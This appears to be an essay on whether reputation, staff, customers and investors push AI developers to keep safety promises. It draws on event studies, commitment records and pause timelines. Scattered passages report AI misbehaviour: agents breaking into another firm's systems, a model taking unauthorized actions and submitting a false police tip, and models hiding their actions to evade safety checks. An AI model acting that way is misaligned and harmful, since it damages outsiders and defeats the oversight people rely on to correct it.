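Outsiders cannot settle this dispute, and they would have the same trouble with almost any employee's accusation. A company has legitimate secrets, and a researcher who shares them carelessly may deserve to lose the job. But whoever is right, the remaining staff will talk less with outside evaluators if they don't know which conversations could end their careers. Korbak and colleagues write that everyone at OpenAI "is left guessing where the line is". GM had the same problem of clarity with its suppliers, and clearer rules would help even if OpenAI's decision was justified.

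For the imaginary developer, the dismissals could lower the chance that an employee exposes dropped safety work. A drop from 2% to 1.5% would be enough to make the hidden work no longer worthwhile. But firing people may also draw attention to the company. Twenty House Democrats asked Altman to protect whistleblowers and to keep OpenAI's model pause in place until independent oversight existed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), an opinion article by people who help AI whistleblowers, argued that the firings showed the danger of leaving companies to regulate themselves.

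Legal protection for whistleblowers helps most when an employee reports a crime or a grave danger. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, protects certain safety staff who report catastrophic risks to the authorities. But a developer that quietly halves its testing time may have broken no law, and an employee who notices may not be able to say that the cut has created any particular danger. She may know only that the company is doing less than people think. Telling a journalist or a customer could look like a breach of confidentiality, even if they need to know.

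### When AI does the work that staff used to see

Staff are useful witnesses because they do the work. Anthropic's model Claude now leads 26% of the company's AI development tasks, according to the critic's list that Mowshowitz reprints. Humans still supervise that work, but they read only a tiny share even of the transcripts that Anthropic's monitoring flags. A researcher who once ran an experiment and saw it go wrong may now read an AI agent's summary instead.

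Automation also weakens employees' threat to leave. If the developer in the recruitment example needs 50 researchers instead of 100, their goodwill is worth only 2.5 a year instead of 5, and the developer will no longer adopt a safety practice that costs 3. In Halac's terms, the company's alternative to keeping its staff happy has improved, and the staff may not know by how much. Halac also finds that a company whose workers have strong bargaining power has a reason to exaggerate how well it could manage without them, so the staff can't just trust what it says about automation.

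A developer's AI agents leave a detailed record of what they did, which human colleagues usually don't. A safety researcher with permission to search those records might see more of the company's work than she could by talking to nearby coworkers. The developer decides who gets that permission and can withdraw it without firing anyone.

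## Do customers and investors punish unsafe firms?

Customers and investors see much less of a developer's safety work than its staff do, but they supply its money. If they leave a company that turns out to be careless, companies have a strong reason to be careful. Economists usually test this with an *event study*. They work out how a company's share price would normally have moved in the days around bad news, given the movement of the whole market, and compare that with the actual change. They then subtract any fines and compensation from the extra fall. The remainder is the *reputational loss*, an estimate of the profit the company will lose because people no longer deal with it on the old terms.

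### Forty British announcements

Event studies work badly when news comes out in pieces. An American company's shareholders may hear about an investigation, then charges, a settlement and private lawsuits over several years. *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (Armour, Mayer and Polo, 2017) reduces this problem by using British data from 2001 to 2011. Regulators there normally named a company only after they had finished investigating it, and they announced the misconduct and the penalty together. Shareholders rarely sued afterwards. The paper analyzes 40 of 341 announcements, chosen because they concerned listed companies or their subsidiaries, had not leaked, gave the full cost and did not coincide with other important news.

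Over the three days around the announcement, share prices fell 1.68% more than market movements would explain. Fines averaged 0.15% of the company's value and compensation 0.12%, which leaves a reputational loss of 1.41%. That is about nine times the fines, or five times the fines and compensation together. But all of the reputational loss came from cases in which the company had wronged its own customers or investors.

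| Victims | Cases | Change in share price | Fines and compensation | Reputational loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Customers or investors | 26 | −2.62% | 0.31% | 2.31% |
| Outsiders | 14 | +0.24% | 0.19% | None detectable |

The first group had wronged customers or investors, mostly by selling people unsuitable financial products, publishing misleading advertisements or telling investors important news too late. The second group had harmed outsiders, for instance by failing to guard against money laundering or trading in ways that distorted market prices. For a company worth £10 billion, wronging customers or investors meant about £31 million in payments and £231 million in lost reputation. The average fine was higher when the victims were outsiders, but shareholders barely reacted.

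Fourteen cases are not many, but Armour and colleagues found the same split when they added back the less clean cases, up to 80 in all, although the estimates became noisier. They also considered whether shareholders were reacting only to the end of profits from the misconduct. If so, shareholders' losses should have been larger for mis-selling than for misconduct that earns a company nothing directly, such as failing to protect customers' confidential data. They found no such difference.

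These losses are large compared with the fines but small compared with the trust rent in the earlier examples. An imaginary developer that makes 100 a year and loses 20 of it loses a fifth of its value, while the British companies lost 2.3% of theirs. If exposure cost the developer only 2.3% of its value, then at the baseline, with a 10% yearly chance that a check exposes skipped work, it would spend at most a little over 2 a year to keep its promise. That is too little to cover the promised safety work, which costs 10. The comparison is rough, since selling one bad product may reveal less about a bank than skipped tests reveal about an AI developer, but it suggests that 20 was on the high side.

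### Polluters pay the fine and little else

*The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) applied a similar method to American companies that broke environmental rules. The companies lost a significant amount of market value, but only about as much as the legal penalties they faced. The following details come from a summary with the same title by Mirova, an investment firm. The study covered 478 violations between 1980 and 2000, and the first press report of an allegation cut the company's value by an average of 1.69%. After allowing for penalties, the researchers could not distinguish the reputational part of the loss from zero. The loss was related to the size of the eventual fine and not to the type of harm.

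Mirova points out that the sample ends before social media and before many investors cared about the environment, so outrage might cost a polluter more now. Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019) tested this in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*. They replicated the original result, then analyzed more recent violations and again found no significant reputational penalty on average.

For companies that deceived their investors with false accounts, by contrast, *Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* attributes about two-thirds of the fall in their value to lost reputation. That reputational loss was more than 7.5 times the legal penalties. An investor who has seen false accounts will want a higher return before lending to that company again. People who live downstream of a polluting factory may have suffered much more, but most of them were never its customers, so they have no business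 to take elsewhere.

So reputation mainly protects people the company needs to deal with again. Armour, Mayer and Polo therefore argue on VoxEU that regulators should penalise wrongs to outsiders much more heavily than wrongs to customers. That is sensible, but legal penalties are an uneven substitute for reputation. In *Environmental Violations, Legal Penalties, and Reputation Costs*, Lott, Karpoff and Rankine (1999) could explain very little of why some polluters paid much more than others, so a company deciding whether to prevent a spill would have had trouble guessing what the spill would cost it.

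### Why a plane crash costs an airline so little

Reputation should give airlines a strong reason to invest in safety. The victims of a crash are mostly customers, crashes are widely reported, and passengers on many routes can choose another airline. Insurance covers most of an airline's direct costs from a crash, but an airline can't insure against passengers staying away, so it should still have a reason to prevent crashes.

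Borenstein and Zimmerman (1988), in *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation*, compared airlines' actual demand after an accident with their estimated expected demand. Accidents had little or no effect on demand before the United States deregulated its airlines in 1978, and there was only weak evidence that later accidents reduced it. The airlines' share prices fell by a statistically significant amount, but the fall was small compared with the total cost of the accident to society.

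To punish a company, customers must therefore be able to leave and must also learn something about the company from the bad news. The British regulators had investigated and established misconduct before anyone heard about it, whereas a plane crash may be bad luck. Passengers may also assume that regulators keep every airline safe enough. Airlines do little to correct this assumption since, as the transport economist Ian Savage notes, they rarely compete openly on safety.

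An AI accident with no published investigation would probably resemble a plane crash in this respect. If an investigator later found that the developer had skipped its tests, the news would be more like the British announcements, and customers would have a much better reason to leave.

### Who gets hurt when AI goes wrong

These studies suggest sorting AI harms by who suffers them, because that largely determines whether customers or investors have a reason to withhold their money.

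| Victim | Example | Who could take business elsewhere | How well reputation should work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The buyer | A coding agent deletes a company's files | The company | Well, if switching is easy |
| The buyer's customers | A bank's chatbot reveals clients' data | The clients, and then the bank | Fairly well, if the bank can trace the fault |
| Strangers | An agent breaks into another firm's systems | Customers who were not hurt | Poorly |
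| Everyone | A model helps someone start an epidemic | Customers, too late to help | Hardly at all |

When the victims are the buyer's customers, they punish the developer indirectly. If the buyer is a bank, for example, its clients blame the bank, the bank loses money, and the bank then blames the developer. This can work, but it can fail at either step. The bank may not know whether the fault lay in the model or in its own software, and some clients can't leave. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, mentions people in the Netherlands whom a fraud-detection algorithm wrongly flagged. People can't switch to a competing government when their own makes a mistake like that.

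Some of the incidents that made AI safety news in 2026 harmed strangers. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, which could have happened whether or not Hugging Face was an OpenAI customer. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) reports that Philadelphia police said an Anthropic model had submitted a false tip in a murder investigation that July. A false tip can put someone under suspicion who has never used an AI model.

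Customers could still react to such events out of self-interest, because a developer whose agents escape into a stranger's systems might let them escape into a customer's next. At the baseline, the imaginary developer keeps its promise as long as at least 10.4 of its trust rent of 20 is at stake, which means that customers who provide a little over half of the rent would have to leave over harm to somebody else. The British evidence is not encouraging, because investors did not seem to expect a bank with poor money-laundering controls to lose its customers. AI might be different, since the same model serves everyone and a fault that hurts a stranger is often a fault in what the customer bought.

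### What the market did after AI incidents

Nobody could run an ordinary event study on the Hugging Face break-in, because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was publicly traded in July 2026. Google's parent company, Alphabet, is publicly traded, but it makes most of its money from advertising. *When AI Fails, What Works?* (2026) cites a fall of more than $100 billion in Alphabet's market value as an example of the financial damage that AI incidents can do. The fall coincided with criticism of the company's technical readiness in AI. Investors who sold for that reason were penalizing Google because they feared it was behind, which is close to the opposite of penalizing it for moving too fast.

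*Whose Risks Count?* (2026) has some of the data that a broader test would need. It matched 1,901 AI incidents to the securities filings of the companies involved, to see whether those companies had told investors about the relevant risks. It suggests that future research link the incidents to fines, lawsuits and share returns. This would help show whether the incidents that companies left out of their filings had cost them nothing or had created financial risks that investors should have heard about.

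Such a study would also face a technical problem. *How Spillover Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (2026), by the economic consulting firm Brattle, warns that AI news about one company often moves the share prices of others. Suppose a developer's shares fall by 3% after an accident. A study that measures this fall against an industry index will report a fall of 4% if customers switch to rivals and the index rises by 1%, but only 1% if investors worry about the whole industry and the index falls by 2%.

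Usage figures don't depend on share prices, but any change after the break-in has to be compared with the trend before it. ChatGPT's market share had fallen below 50% for the first time by June 2026, a month before the break-in (Hale, 2026, *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time*). More than a billion people still used it every month. *ChatGPT’s market share goes below 50% for the first time* (Sunil, 2026) attributed the decline to a maturing market in which Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude were gaining users, and *ChatGPT loses majority market share for first time as rivals grow* (Shah, 2026) also mentioned a backlash among users. Because ChatGPT's share was already falling, a further fall in the autumn would not show that the break-in had driven users away.

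A better test would compare different kinds of customers. Businesses that give AI agents access to their own systems had much more to fear from the break-in than people who use a chatbot for recipes. If lost trust drove customers away, the rate at which customers left OpenAI should have risen more among those businesses than among recipe users in the weeks after the news. If customers left for a better rival product, there is no particular reason for such a difference to appear in those weeks.

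Character.AI, which offered AI companions for people to chat with, went bankrupt in October 2026 after lawsuits over the deaths of users who were minors. Bankruptcy is about the harshest penalty a market can impose, but a damaged reputation may not have caused this one. Lawsuits cost a company money even if no users leave, and a young company can fail because it never earned enough. To credit reputation, one would have to know whether users, parents or business partners left because of the deaths, and whether the company could have survived its legal bills if they had stayed.

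It is similarly hard to separate legal penalties from reputational ones in the lawsuits that American states have brought against OpenAI. The company could have to pay damages, and it could also lose subscribers who cancel because of the evidence in court. While a case is running, investors and customers are reacting to both the legal and the reputational threat.

### The customer that left over a promise kept

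In 2026, a very large customer left an AI developer over a disagreement about terms, not because of an accident. After Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms on surveillance and autonomous weapons, President Trump said in February that he had directed all federal agencies to stop using its technology. Fortune (2026) reported that by June the Pentagon said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models.

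A government has motives that an ordinary customer lacks. In August, a federal district court ruled that the government had retaliated against Anthropic, although in September a divided appeals panel upheld the department's designation of the company as a supply-chain risk. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports these rulings in its account of the prospectus that Anthropic published in October before its planned share sale. Anthropic warns in the prospectus that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends, and that other customers may delay buying or demand extra protection in their contracts.

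Some customers will pay less for a careful developer, rather than more as the theory has assumed, because safety limits get in the way of what they want to do. Suppose that keeping its promise earns the imaginary developer an extra 20 a year from customers who value safety but loses it 15 a year from one who resents the limits. Its trust rent is then 5, less than half of what it needs at the baseline.

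### What Anthropic told its future shareholders

About 90 of the roughly 300 pages in Anthropic's prospectus cover risks. According to ABC News, the company says they could damage its "reputation and brand" as well as its business and finances. It also admits that its safeguards are incomplete and that people have got around them before. The length of the risk section is poor evidence of how worried the company is, because shareholders can sue over dangers a company failed to mention, which gives its lawyers good reason to mention everything. Chakravorti notes that the prospectus even lists Anthropic's habit of talking openly about AI risk as a risk, since opponents in court could use its statements against it.

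His main complaint is that the prospectus covers how AI could hurt Anthropic's shareholders but leaves out how Anthropic's products could hurt everyone else. He has a stake in the argument, since he keeps a public register of AI harms and wants Anthropic to file a second document about harms to other people. But *Whose Risks Count?* found much the same in securities filings generally. Companies' disclosures seemed to catch up with a harm only where somebody could hold the company accountable for it. This is to be expected in documents written for investors, and it means that investors who rely on them will learn least about harm to third parties.

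Even an investor who cares only about money has some reason to want careful developers. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, an analyst says that a failure by an AI agent could hurt shareholders through legal liability, tighter regulation, higher security costs, slower launches or damaged trust among business customers. Only the last of these is a loss of reputation. Reputation may matter more for Anthropic than for most developers because, as the analyst notes, safety is central to its brand.

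Anthropic also tells investors that its ability to measure its models' alignment may decline, because the models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, partly by hiding what they are doing, Nolan reports. If that happens, a developer could neglect a danger without realising it, and fear of losing customers would do little to prevent this because customers could not see the danger either.

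According to the prospectus, no single insurer, and possibly not even the whole insurance industry, could cover the damage from the worst accidents. Insurance weakens a company's reason to be careful because the insurer pays for the damage, but it also gives the insurer a reason to inspect companies and charge careless ones more. For accidents that insurers can cover, an AI developer could therefore face a financial penalty for skipping tests even if its customers never found out.

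Insurers have no reason to charge for the risk of damage above those limits, because they would not pay for it. In the earlier example, a catastrophe did 100,000 of damage to other people, and the developer's future profits were worth 900. If the developer gave up all 900 and insurers paid another 900, the victims would still bear more than 98% of the damage.

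## Have AI developers kept their safety promises?

Customers, investors and staff can punish a broken promise only if they can tell that the developer broke it. AI developers have been making public safety promises since 2023, so some are now old enough to check. Developers have kept some, publicly changed others and appear to have broken at least one. Outsiders cannot check many of the rest.

| Date | Promise | Outcome |
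| --- | --- | --- |
| July 2023 | Seven companies tell the White House they will test, secure and report on their models | Kept in part; security mostly impossible to check |
| July 2023 | OpenAI will give one safety team 20% of the compute it has secured | Broken, on the best evidence |
| September 2023 | Anthropic will add stronger safeguards as its models become more dangerous | Kept in May 2025, when it activated the next level |
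| September 2023 | Anthropic will pause if it cannot add those safeguards in time | Revised openly, February 2026 |
| December 2023 | OpenAI will not release a model that is still high-risk after safeguards | Revised openly, April 2025, to allow for what rivals do |
| May 2024 | Sixteen companies will publish safety frameworks by February 2025 | Kept by some, late or missing from others |
| May 2024 | The same companies will not build a model if they cannot contain its risks | Impossible to check |

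### What the White House got

Seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made promises to the Biden administration in July 2023. Eight more signed in September, and Apple joined a year later. They promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous abilities, to share information about risks and to protect their *model weights*, the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief could copy. The government set no penalty for breaking a promise and did not arrange for anyone to check.

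Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the promises into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for answers in what each of 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, Anthropic scored 80% and Apple scored lowest with 13%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17% and 11 of them scored zero.

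A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence that a company kept its promise, not that the company broke it. Most of the promises did not require companies to publish such evidence, and a company that discloses little about its security may still have excellent security. But at least one company had a satisfactory public answer to each question about model weights, so Wang and colleagues think the others could safely disclose more.

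All 16 companies reported what their models can do, which also helps sell the models. This fits the earlier prediction that a developer will keep up the work outsiders can see and neglect the rest. But the scores would look much the same if every company had kept all its promises, because work kept private earns no points.

The passing scores are not very reliable either. Meta got credit for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents some abuse from being detected. The two people scoring each answer initially disagreed on about a quarter of the answers, partly because the promises were vague. GM and its suppliers had the same problem with unclear promises.

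The first seven signatories averaged 69%, and the eight that signed in September averaged 45%. The first group may have had more reputation to lose, or they may have promised things they were already doing. The study has no scores from before the promises, so it can't be used to check the second explanation.

### A deadline and a limit in Seoul

At an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris the following February. Each company would say what level of risk it considered intolerable. The companies also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below that level.

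Anyone could check whether a company had published a framework. Elon Musk's company xAI published a draft in February 2025 and said a revised version would follow within three months, but didn't release it until August. By early 2026, 12 companies had a framework of this kind, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* by Williams and Freund. The Seoul promise did not prompt all 12, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published theirs before the summit.

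The promise not to build an uncontainable model is much harder to check. Each company sets its own limit, decides whether a model has reached it and can change the limit later, so it could keep this promise without ever giving up a model it wanted to build.

### The team that was owed a fifth of the compute

OpenAI's promise of July 2023 looked far easier to check, since it named an amount and a recipient. The company promised 20% of the compute it had secured by then to a team led by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever that worked on controlling superhuman AI. OpenAI gave the team four years, but it lasted less than one. In May 2024, after both leaders had resigned, Fortune reported that the team had never received close to that share. About half a dozen people familiar with the team said OpenAI's leadership had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

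OpenAI never explained how it would count the 20% of compute it promised. If it meant the total over four years, it could have delivered most of the compute in the last year and still kept its promise. But with three years left, it broke up the team that was supposed to receive the compute. OpenAI may have given some of it to safety researchers elsewhere in the company, but outsiders have no figures to show whether it did.

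Even if OpenAI had delivered the full amount, it would have been a smaller share of the company's compute each year. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute by July 2023. It would have owed the team 20 units over four years, or 5 a year. If the company was using 500 units a year by the end, the team would have been getting 1% of its compute. The 20% that OpenAI announced in August 2026 is a separate figure for the extra compute that monitoring uses.

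OpenAI does not seem to have lost many customers by breaking this promise, given ChatGPT's huge audience two years later. Most of those users had probably never heard of the team, and the rest could learn what happened to its compute only because insiders talked to a reporter.

### Promises with an exception for rivals

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, its December 2023 policy for managing severe risks, ruled out releasing any model that OpenAI still rated as high-risk after adding safeguards. In April 2025 OpenAI added an exception, writing that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the danger had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also said it would still be more protective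 than the rival.

Those are sensible conditions, but OpenAI would judge for itself whether it had met most of them. The exception also means that customers can't tell how much caution OpenAI has promised without knowing what its least careful rival is doing.

Anthropic already had a similar exception, in a footnote. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, set levels of dangerous ability and the safeguards each level required. Williams and Freund report that the original policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". The second version, in October 2024, also allowed this if a rival was about to reach one of the danger levels without equivalent safeguards. Many readers missed this change, and Williams and Freund say Anthropic failed to correct the impression that its promise to pause was binding.

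In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless" it had measures in place to keep the risks acceptable. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the strictest safeguards, including security strong enough to stop a government from stealing a model, became recommendations for the whole industry. The company wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic kept the protections it already had, such as filters that block help with biological weapons.

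Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It added that this had not happened yet but seemed likely enough to prepare for. Semafor reported that one executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

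Anthropic (2026) also said that its danger levels had been harder to apply than it expected. Because its models passed most of the quick biology tests, it could no longer show that the risk was low, but the results were not enough to show that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial did not settle the question, and by the time such trials finish, stronger models are available. Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that it had reached a danger level, because reaching one could force a pause.

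Anthropic replaced its promise to pause with promises to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months and a list of safety goals, which it says are not hard commitments. It also promised to delay a highly capable model if it cannot make a strong argument that the risk is contained, provided that either it has a clear lead or all its close rivals can make that argument. These promises should be easier to keep, since Anthropic would lose little ground by keeping them. However, Anthropic decides whether the conditions for a delay are met.

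Williams and Freund disliked the revision at first but came to see it more favourably. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise that the company would not keep. But they say that releasing a dangerous model in breach of the old promise would have caused an outcry, and they expect a much weaker reaction if Anthropic publishes a report admitting that the risk is too high and releases the model anyway. In terms of the imaginary developer example, Anthropic reduced the trust it would lose by going ahead. Williams and Freund also worry that other companies will copy the weaker promises but not the reports.

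### How much the pauses stopped

Developers have also accepted delays that no published promise clearly required. Most of these were narrower than the word "pause" suggests.

| Developer and date | What it held back | For how long | What continued |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | General access to its Mythos model | Less than three months by one count, four by another | Use by a few selected organisations |
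| Anthropic, summer 2026 | Higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models, and some hacking tests | Several weeks for the training | Other training |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | Reinforcement learning on the newest models meant for release | Two weeks | Smaller training jobs and tests |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | Its largest planned training run | No end date when announced | Smaller training jobs and tests |
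| Anthropic, November 2026 | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, until January | Sale of existing models |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | General release of new frontier models | Until its misuse filters improve | Sale of existing models |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | Full use of one frontier model by its own staff | Until it had tested more and improved its controls | Limited use by staff |

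Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error, usually after pretraining, in which the model learns from huge amounts of text. Constantin reported that OpenAI used its two weeks to strengthen its research systems and attack them in tests. The Hugging Face breach and Astra's hacking ability had already given the company strong reasons to stop that were unrelated to customers' trust.

Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported on 1 September that Anthropic had paused some training and tests after three incidents it disclosed in July, although it said it did not need to slow down. Most of the reinforcement learning had resumed by then. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that both companies' changes were a good first step but that the field needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than case-by-case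 decisions by companies.

The Mythos delay is easier to date because customers could see whether they had access. In April, Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic was keeping the model from the general public over cybersecurity concerns while selling a weaker one. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards against hacking and dangerous biology. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) put the delay at less than three months, while Constantin's *I take responsibility* (2026) reports that Amodei has said the company held Mythos back for four months. The two counts may start from different dates, for example if the model was ready before Anthropic announced it.

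It would be hard to tell from sales after the release how much the delay cost, because the White House shut down Anthropic's flagship models within a week, as Stan (2026) describes in *Anthropic's AI safety paradox*.

News reports conflated the November delays. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) applied the six weeks to the public release. Amodei wrote that the six weeks apply to pretraining and that no incident prompted the delay, in a passage of his essay quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the delay was mainly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment.

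Amodei calls six weeks very substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be half of a three-month lead. But a commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the six weeks on their later training anyway. Nobody outside the company could answer. Another commenter thought such a deception would be so blatant that an employee would expose it.

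Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic had also reassigned dozens of technical staff to safety and security work indefinitely in recent months, and was moving more than 100 others. This may be a better sign of commitment than the delay, because those people can't build the next model at the same time. Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help develop later ones, and Amodei wants the law to require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days.

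### Nine criticisms and nine sacrifices

In October 2026 Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, published a list of nine reasons he doubted Anthropic's commitment to safety. They included deals for $500 billion of compute, the revised scaling policy, and a second policy with no binding rules on how the company uses models internally. Another was a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that a misconfiguration best explained incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders. Anthropic later walked back that claim.

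Amodei replied with a list of his own. He said the choices on it had been very costly to Anthropic over the past year and "far outweigh" Calvin's examples. As Mowshowitz summarises them, Anthropic had:

- supported California's SB 53
- filtered biology requests very strictly
- delayed Mythos
- published an essay calling for regulation
- refused the Pentagon's terms
- supported controls on chip exports
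- declined to sell to companies based in China
- published long safety reports
- contributed 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund

Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled three of Calvin's examples better, including the letter. He called the compute deals ordinary business and defended the policy changes as necessary flexibility.

Only some of Amodei's examples are safety investment in the sense used here. Filtering biology requests and delaying Mythos directly lower the chance that Anthropic's models cause harm, whereas supporting a law or giving away stock might do so only indirectly. Mowshowitz agrees that the examples required substantial sacrifices, but thinks that other legitimate considerations, some of them not obvious to the public, compelled the company to act in several cases.

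Calvin's list is largely about how fast Anthropic is going and how much power it is gaining, while Amodei's is about what it has given up. A company that believes it must lead to make others careful would pursue speed and power and also make sacrifices. For a customer deciding whether to rely on a promise, the most relevant item on either list is probably the scaling policy, because Anthropic withdrew a commitment it had made there.

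### Was the revision an honest update?

A company may change a promise in good faith because it has learned something new, or renege to avoid the burden of keeping it. The timing of Anthropic's revision fits either explanation. Anthropic gave up its promise to pause before it had been required to do so, so it was not escaping a pause already under way. But competition was hardly new to the company in 2026, since the first version of the promise already included an exception in case rivals were reckless.

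Each of Anthropic's four revisions from October 2024 to February 2026 loosened something, according to the company's own list. The company first doubled the maximum time between full assessments from three months to six, then dropped a promise to define the tests for each danger level one level in advance. In May 2025, the same month it activated its next level of security, it stopped requiring that level to withstand sophisticated insiders. In February 2026 it dropped its promise to pause.

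Suppose an honest company's revisions loosen its promises half the time and an opportunist's do so nine times in ten. Someone who starts out thinking the two equally likely should put the chance of opportunism at 64% after one loosening and 91% after four in a row. But 91% would be too harsh on Anthropic, because three of its four revisions also added something, such as new danger levels or the risk reports. Anthropic also gave reasons at the time, for example that assessing models every three months had left its teams too little time to improve their methods. It had issued four more versions by July 2026, and someone could score every change in them by whether it made the company's obligations more or less expensive to meet.

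A better test will come if rivals become more careful. Anthropic says it cannot promise the strictest safeguards because others might not match them. If its rivals adopt security that can keep out a government, Anthropic should adopt it too, even if that means a delay. If it finds a different reason not to, competition was probably an excuse. The November delay is some evidence in Anthropic's favour, because the company held up its next model to improve security nine months after saying it could not promise to adopt such safeguards alone.

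### Was the sacrifice sincere?

A costly delay is weak evidence that a company cares about safety if the company would have accepted it for profit alone. At the baseline, the imaginary developer would give up as much as 19.3 in a year to avoid losing its customers' trust. If it accepts a delay that costs 15, customers cannot tell whether it did so out of concern for safety or to keep their business. A delay that cost 40 would show that it had some motive besides keeping their trust, though that motive might be fear of a regulator. Outsiders cannot apply this test to Anthropic or OpenAI because they know neither what the delay cost nor what the company's trust rent is worth.

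Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the November announcement. Investors may have thought the delay would cost the company little, or that customers would value the extra care. Either would suggest that self-interest was enough to explain the delay. But this was one morning's trading in a company that had been listed for less than two weeks, and rumours of an Anthropic breakthrough in codebreaking, which had spread over the weekend, may also have raised the price.

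The clearest evidence that a company acts from conviction would be safety work it expected nobody to notice. If auditors later found that a developer had kept its hidden monitoring fully staffed through a year when no one was checking, fear of losing customers could not explain it. Records of how Anthropic used its chips between November and January would show whether it gave up any training. It would also help to know whether the reassigned staff are still doing safety work a year from now, when few people will remember the announcement.

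Customers have a practical reason to care whether a developer is careful for profit or from conviction, because the two motives fail in different circumstances. A developer motivated by profit will stop being careful when trust is no longer worth the expense. One motivated by conviction may continue at a loss until its leaders are replaced or decide that staying ahead matters more. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts for the sake of argument that Amodei's concern is genuine but still objects to letting the industry regulate itself.

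Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post does not expect Amodei to fake a pause now, because he would lose trust for very little gain. The commenter makes an exception for the last few months before superintelligence, when the gain could be far larger. If that is right, customers could learn little about what Anthropic would do next from even a perfect record up to that point.

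## What happens when the future counts for less?

A developer may stop protecting its customers' trust because its owners want profit sooner, or because they doubt that trust will still be worth anything in a few years. The discount factor, δ, is *patience* multiplied by *survival*. Patience is the value today of one unit of certain profit next year, and survival is the chance that customers' trust will still earn the developer anything next year.

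In the baseline case, the safety work costs 10, the trust rent is 20 and an outside check has a 10% chance of catching skipped work. The developer then keeps its promise if δ is at least 0.817, so a patience of 0.9 is enough if trust is sure to keep its value. Now suppose there is a 15% chance each year that a rival's breakthrough or a government takeover makes trust worthless. Then δ falls to 0.9 × 0.85, or 0.765. The most the developer would spend to keep its promise drops from 19.3 to 7.4, which is less than the safety work costs, so it stops the work.

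| Yearly chance of upheaval | δ at a patience of 0.9 | δ at a patience of 0.95 | δ at perfect patience |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.900, kept | 0.950, kept | 1.000, kept |
| 5% | 0.855, kept | 0.903, kept | 0.950, kept |
| 10% | 0.810, broken | 0.855, kept | 0.900, kept |
| 15% | 0.765, broken | 0.808, broken | 0.850, kept |
| 20% | 0.720, broken | 0.760, broken | 0.800, broken |

Even owners who valued next year's profit as highly as this year's would break the promise if the chance of upheaval were above about 18% a year. But an upheaval matters here only if it destroys the trust rent. If half of all upheavals left that rent intact, a 15% chance of upheaval would count as 7.5%, and the developer with a patience of 0.9 would keep its promise.

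### When everyone knows the last year

A known end date weakens the incentive to invest in safety more than an uncertain one. Suppose everyone knows the year after which customers' trust will be worthless. Even if customers naively trusted the developer until then, it would skip the safety work in each of the last five years, because too little rent would remain to outweigh the 10 it saves. Customers who work this out won't pay for safety in those five years. Without that future rent, the developer has no reason to keep its promise in the years just before, and the same reasoning repeats back to the present, as in Klein and Leffler's account of a firm's last year.

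With a 9% chance of upheaval each year, trust lasts about 11 years on average, and the promise barely survives at a patience of 0.9. A known end date 11 years away would destroy the promise immediately, at least if everyone reasoned perfectly, but people usually don't. The students in the Zurich labour-market experiment knew which round was the last, and their effort dropped sharply only near the end. A known end date would therefore probably ruin a safety promise only in its last few years.

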